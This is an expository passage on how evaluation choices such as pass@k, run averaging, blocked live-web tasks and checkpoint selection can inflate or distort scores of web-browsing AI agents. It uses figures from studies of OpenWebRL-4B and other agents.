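Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 could show a 32-point lead even if the models were identical. OpenWebRL-4B, for example, scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web with one attempt per task and over 90% with pass@4. The best GPT-5 score in the same paper is 57.7%, so using pass@4 only for OpenWebRL-4B would increase its lead from about 9 points to more than 32. Yang and colleagues avoid this by reporting pass@4 separately.

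Pass@k can also affect a comparison when both models use it. Yoon and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by 8.3 points on a test that allowed eight attempts. The larger model might still be right more often on a single attempt, which is what most users would notice. The test had only 120 questions, so the interval for that lead is wide, from about −4 to 21 points if the runs were independent.

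Comparing an average of four runs with a single run is less of a problem, because both estimate the same thing. The comparison becomes unfair if a team runs one model several times and reports only its best score. Averaging runs can't remove the error that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen. On 300 questions like those in the invented example, the standard error would be 2.8 points for one run and 2.1 for an average of four, but it would never fall below 1.7, however many runs the team averaged.

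### Live websites and the choice of checkpoint

A second run on the live web can differ from the first because a site is down or has started to block bots. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by OpenWebRL-4B and attributed 51 to access or environment problems and 27 to poor reasoning or losing track of requirements. Two models tested on different days can therefore get different scores partly because of how the sites behaved. Alternating their runs over several days would spread such problems more evenly between the models.

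Testers also differ in how they count blocked tasks. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and sites block it on 10, its score is 60% with all tasks included and 66.7% without the blocked ones. Yang and colleagues report both kinds of score. Excluding blocked tasks measures the model's skill better, but it can inflate the score of an agent whose own behaviour triggers the blocks.

Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can also inflate a fine-tuned model's score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above their true level on average. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest test score and reports that score gives the model an advantage over a frozen model tested once.

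Yang and colleagues tracked their model's success on Online-Mind2Web during training, which biases the result only if it influenced their choice of checkpoint or settings. In one experiment, they updated the model three times on each batch of attempts, and its evaluation score peaked early and then fell, so the choice of checkpoint would have mattered. But OpenWebRL-4B gained 35 points on Online-Mind2Web, from 32.0% to 67.0%, far more than the choice of checkpoint could plausibly add. It also gained 21.5 points on WebVoyager and 30.7 on DeepShop.

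The usual safeguard is to choose the checkpoint on separate validation tasks and then run the test once. Sagar and colleagues divided GAIA's 165 public tasks into 90 for training, 24 for validation and 51 for testing. This kept the test questions out of model selection but left a small test, so the interval for SHIFT's lead on GAIA is almost 19 points wide.
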